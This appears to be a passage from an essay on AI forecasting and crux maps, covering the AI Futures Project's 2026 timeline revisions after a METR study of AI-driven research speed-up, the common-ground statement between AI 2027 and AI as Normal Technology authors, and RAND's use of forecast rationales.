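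Even people who identified the right causes of AI progress often gave numbers that were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 essay, which argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computing power per problem, would continue through 2028. So far they have, but his forecasts of the resulting progress by the end of 2026 were too low. A crux map built from his essay would have listed the right factors without showing how much they should change a forecast.

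### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a better test because it uses an explicit model whose assumptions were on record before the news arrived. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo nevertheless brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for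 coding.

By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies instead of METR's task lengths, though its forecast dates had hardly changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length an automated coder would need, and that people disagreed about whether the trend in task lengths would steepen.

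Then, on 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they meant the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%.

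The forecasters' published forecast is close to what their earlier assumptions implied. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, which is the speed-up they infer from METR's figures. They then reran the old model, kept only the simulated futures that reached 1.7, and got a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later. People in FRI's adversarial collaboration kept less closely to what they had said would change their minds, since some of them moved for reasons they had said would hardly matter.

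The model existed before the news, which helps, but Lifland and colleagues did the filtering afterwards. They also believe something in the model was wrong, because it had made the finding look so unlikely, and they haven't settled what. A forecast that follows from it therefore isn't necessarily good.

The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. It assumes that the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and that AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). 凤凰网 reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 for the overall speed-up when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. If AI's share stayed at 80%, its contribution would be between 1.08 and 2.52. The 80% is itself a guess, and at 50% an overall speed-up of 1.9 would put AI's contribution at only 1.45. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but removed the supporting evidence from the public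 version.

Forecasters make conditional forecasts as if they will learn the answer for certain, but here they learned only an estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, they should raise their probability that it is real to 25%. If they trusted METR enough to put the false alarm rate at 1%, they should raise it to 77%. Two people with identical conditional forecasts could therefore react very differently to this report, and a crux map that records only those forecasts would not show why.

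In this case people did react differently. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the responses. In it, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many other people remained sceptical.

The group's favourite indicator changed twice in 2026, from task lengths to the productivity of engineers and then to METR's estimate for a whole company, but the underlying crux, how much AI speeds up AI research, stayed the same. A list of cruxes written as specific near-term indicators, as FRI's are, can go out of date in months even if it correctly identifies what matters.

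### Opponents who wrote down their agreements

The group's best-known opponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* also came out in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The two sides first argued in public. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. Only some of the six could be cruxes in the strict sense. Whether AI will spread slowly is a factual question, but no discovery would settle whether to give "speculative" risks a low priority, because that is a question about how to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) included a section on why a middle ground was hard to find.

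In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Their November article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement.

The *AI 2027* team conceded that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best people at virtually everything, but works faster and more cheaply. They thought this would probably not arrive before 2029, though only barely. They also accepted that AI might still be unable to book flights reliably at the end of 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it will matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed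 or stopped being useful.

That last concession is the most informative because it specifies what would count against the theory. Kapoor and Narayanan had also named an earlier warning sign, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI. They wrote that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved", but didn't say how much more likely, so nobody can check later whether they changed their view enough. A reader of the statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's mind most. The same reader asked the *AI 2027* team what would follow if AI did 60–70% of research tasks but people still had to supply the ideas. The CRUX study later found something like that division of labour.

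Two sides can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after the statement appeared, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although some people would not call a mathematical proof science. The agreement about dates didn't last either. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Because the two sides now disagree about the next year or so, events can soon show who is right.

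In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as that update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt too slowly for society to change at the same speed. Narayanan still treats self-improvement as the thing that could overturn the framework, but says in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* that he is "not particularly losing sleep over it". Even so, measuring progress towards it comes first on the research agenda of their new organisation, STABL. This is good evidence that a crux can direct research without changing the researchers' minds.

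Kapoor and colleagues also explain why METR's finding might not change their minds. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable results, so a faster rise in the index is the kind of evidence they discount. The main result that supports them comes from their own project, and none of the 17 researchers who launched it is on the *AI 2027* team. In 2025 the two sides said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the futures they predict. They need such a measure more now, and they need to agree in advance on what its results would mean.

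### Use inside institutions

RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, runs forecasting tournaments for its own analysts. It judges their rationales as well as their accuracy, and gives them AI summaries of what other forecasters wrote. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two successful participants describe how they worked. Chris Adams liked the summaries. He corrected his forecast about the US Space Force's budget after he realized from other people's rationales that he had misread the measure. Joseph Matveyenko learned from other forecasters that what he called a base rate wasn't one.

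These changes came from reading rationales, but they fixed mistakes and didn't resolve disagreements. The forecasts have had less influence. Matveyenko said he hadn't yet used them directly in his research, though he had used similar techniques, such as breaking a question into parts. Adams thought that forecasts of very unlikely events had little practical value and preferred questions about quantities. If analysts elsewhere agree, they may find little use for the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which takes up much of the debate about AI risk.

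METR is an example of more direct use, because it builds evaluations and asked forecasters which results would be meaningful. There is little other evidence, and no published study appears to have followed officials, grant-makers or company managers to find out whether they read rationales or crux lists, or whether reading them changes their decisions. Karger's remark that policymakers distrust a bare number is plausible, but it describes what they ask for, which they may not use.

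### When nobody changes their mind

A crux map might be useful even if no reader changes their forecast, because it can show which disagreements don't affect a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by a tenth. Anyone who puts the chance of that loss above 1% would find the safeguard worth buying. Two forecasters who put it at 2% and 20% should therefore both buy it, even though they disagree by a factor of ten. A crux matters for this purchase only if resolving it would take one of them below 1%.

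The signatories of the joint statement disagree sharply about the long run, but they all want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no AI in control of critical systems. A legislator who cares about those measures doesn't have to decide who is right about superintelligence. One commenter was glad that the statement removed expert disagreement as an excuse for delaying precautions.

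The objection is that people agree most easily about measures that impose little burden or that nobody has specified. The statement doesn't specify how much delay an audit may cause or who pays for it. The common ground doesn't extend to the most burdensome measure, slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues now call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy time, but they put resilience and institutional reform at the centre. A map can show policymakers where the crux is, but they still have to take a position on it to choose between those programmes.

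The case for crux maps also risks becoming impossible to refute if they count as a success whether or not people change their minds. They also take a lot of time. If the median hours are typical, participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration worked about 1,200 hours in total, not counting staff time. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would give a random half of a group of grant-makers the forecasts alone and the other half the forecasts with a crux map, then compare how they divide a budget and what research they ask for.
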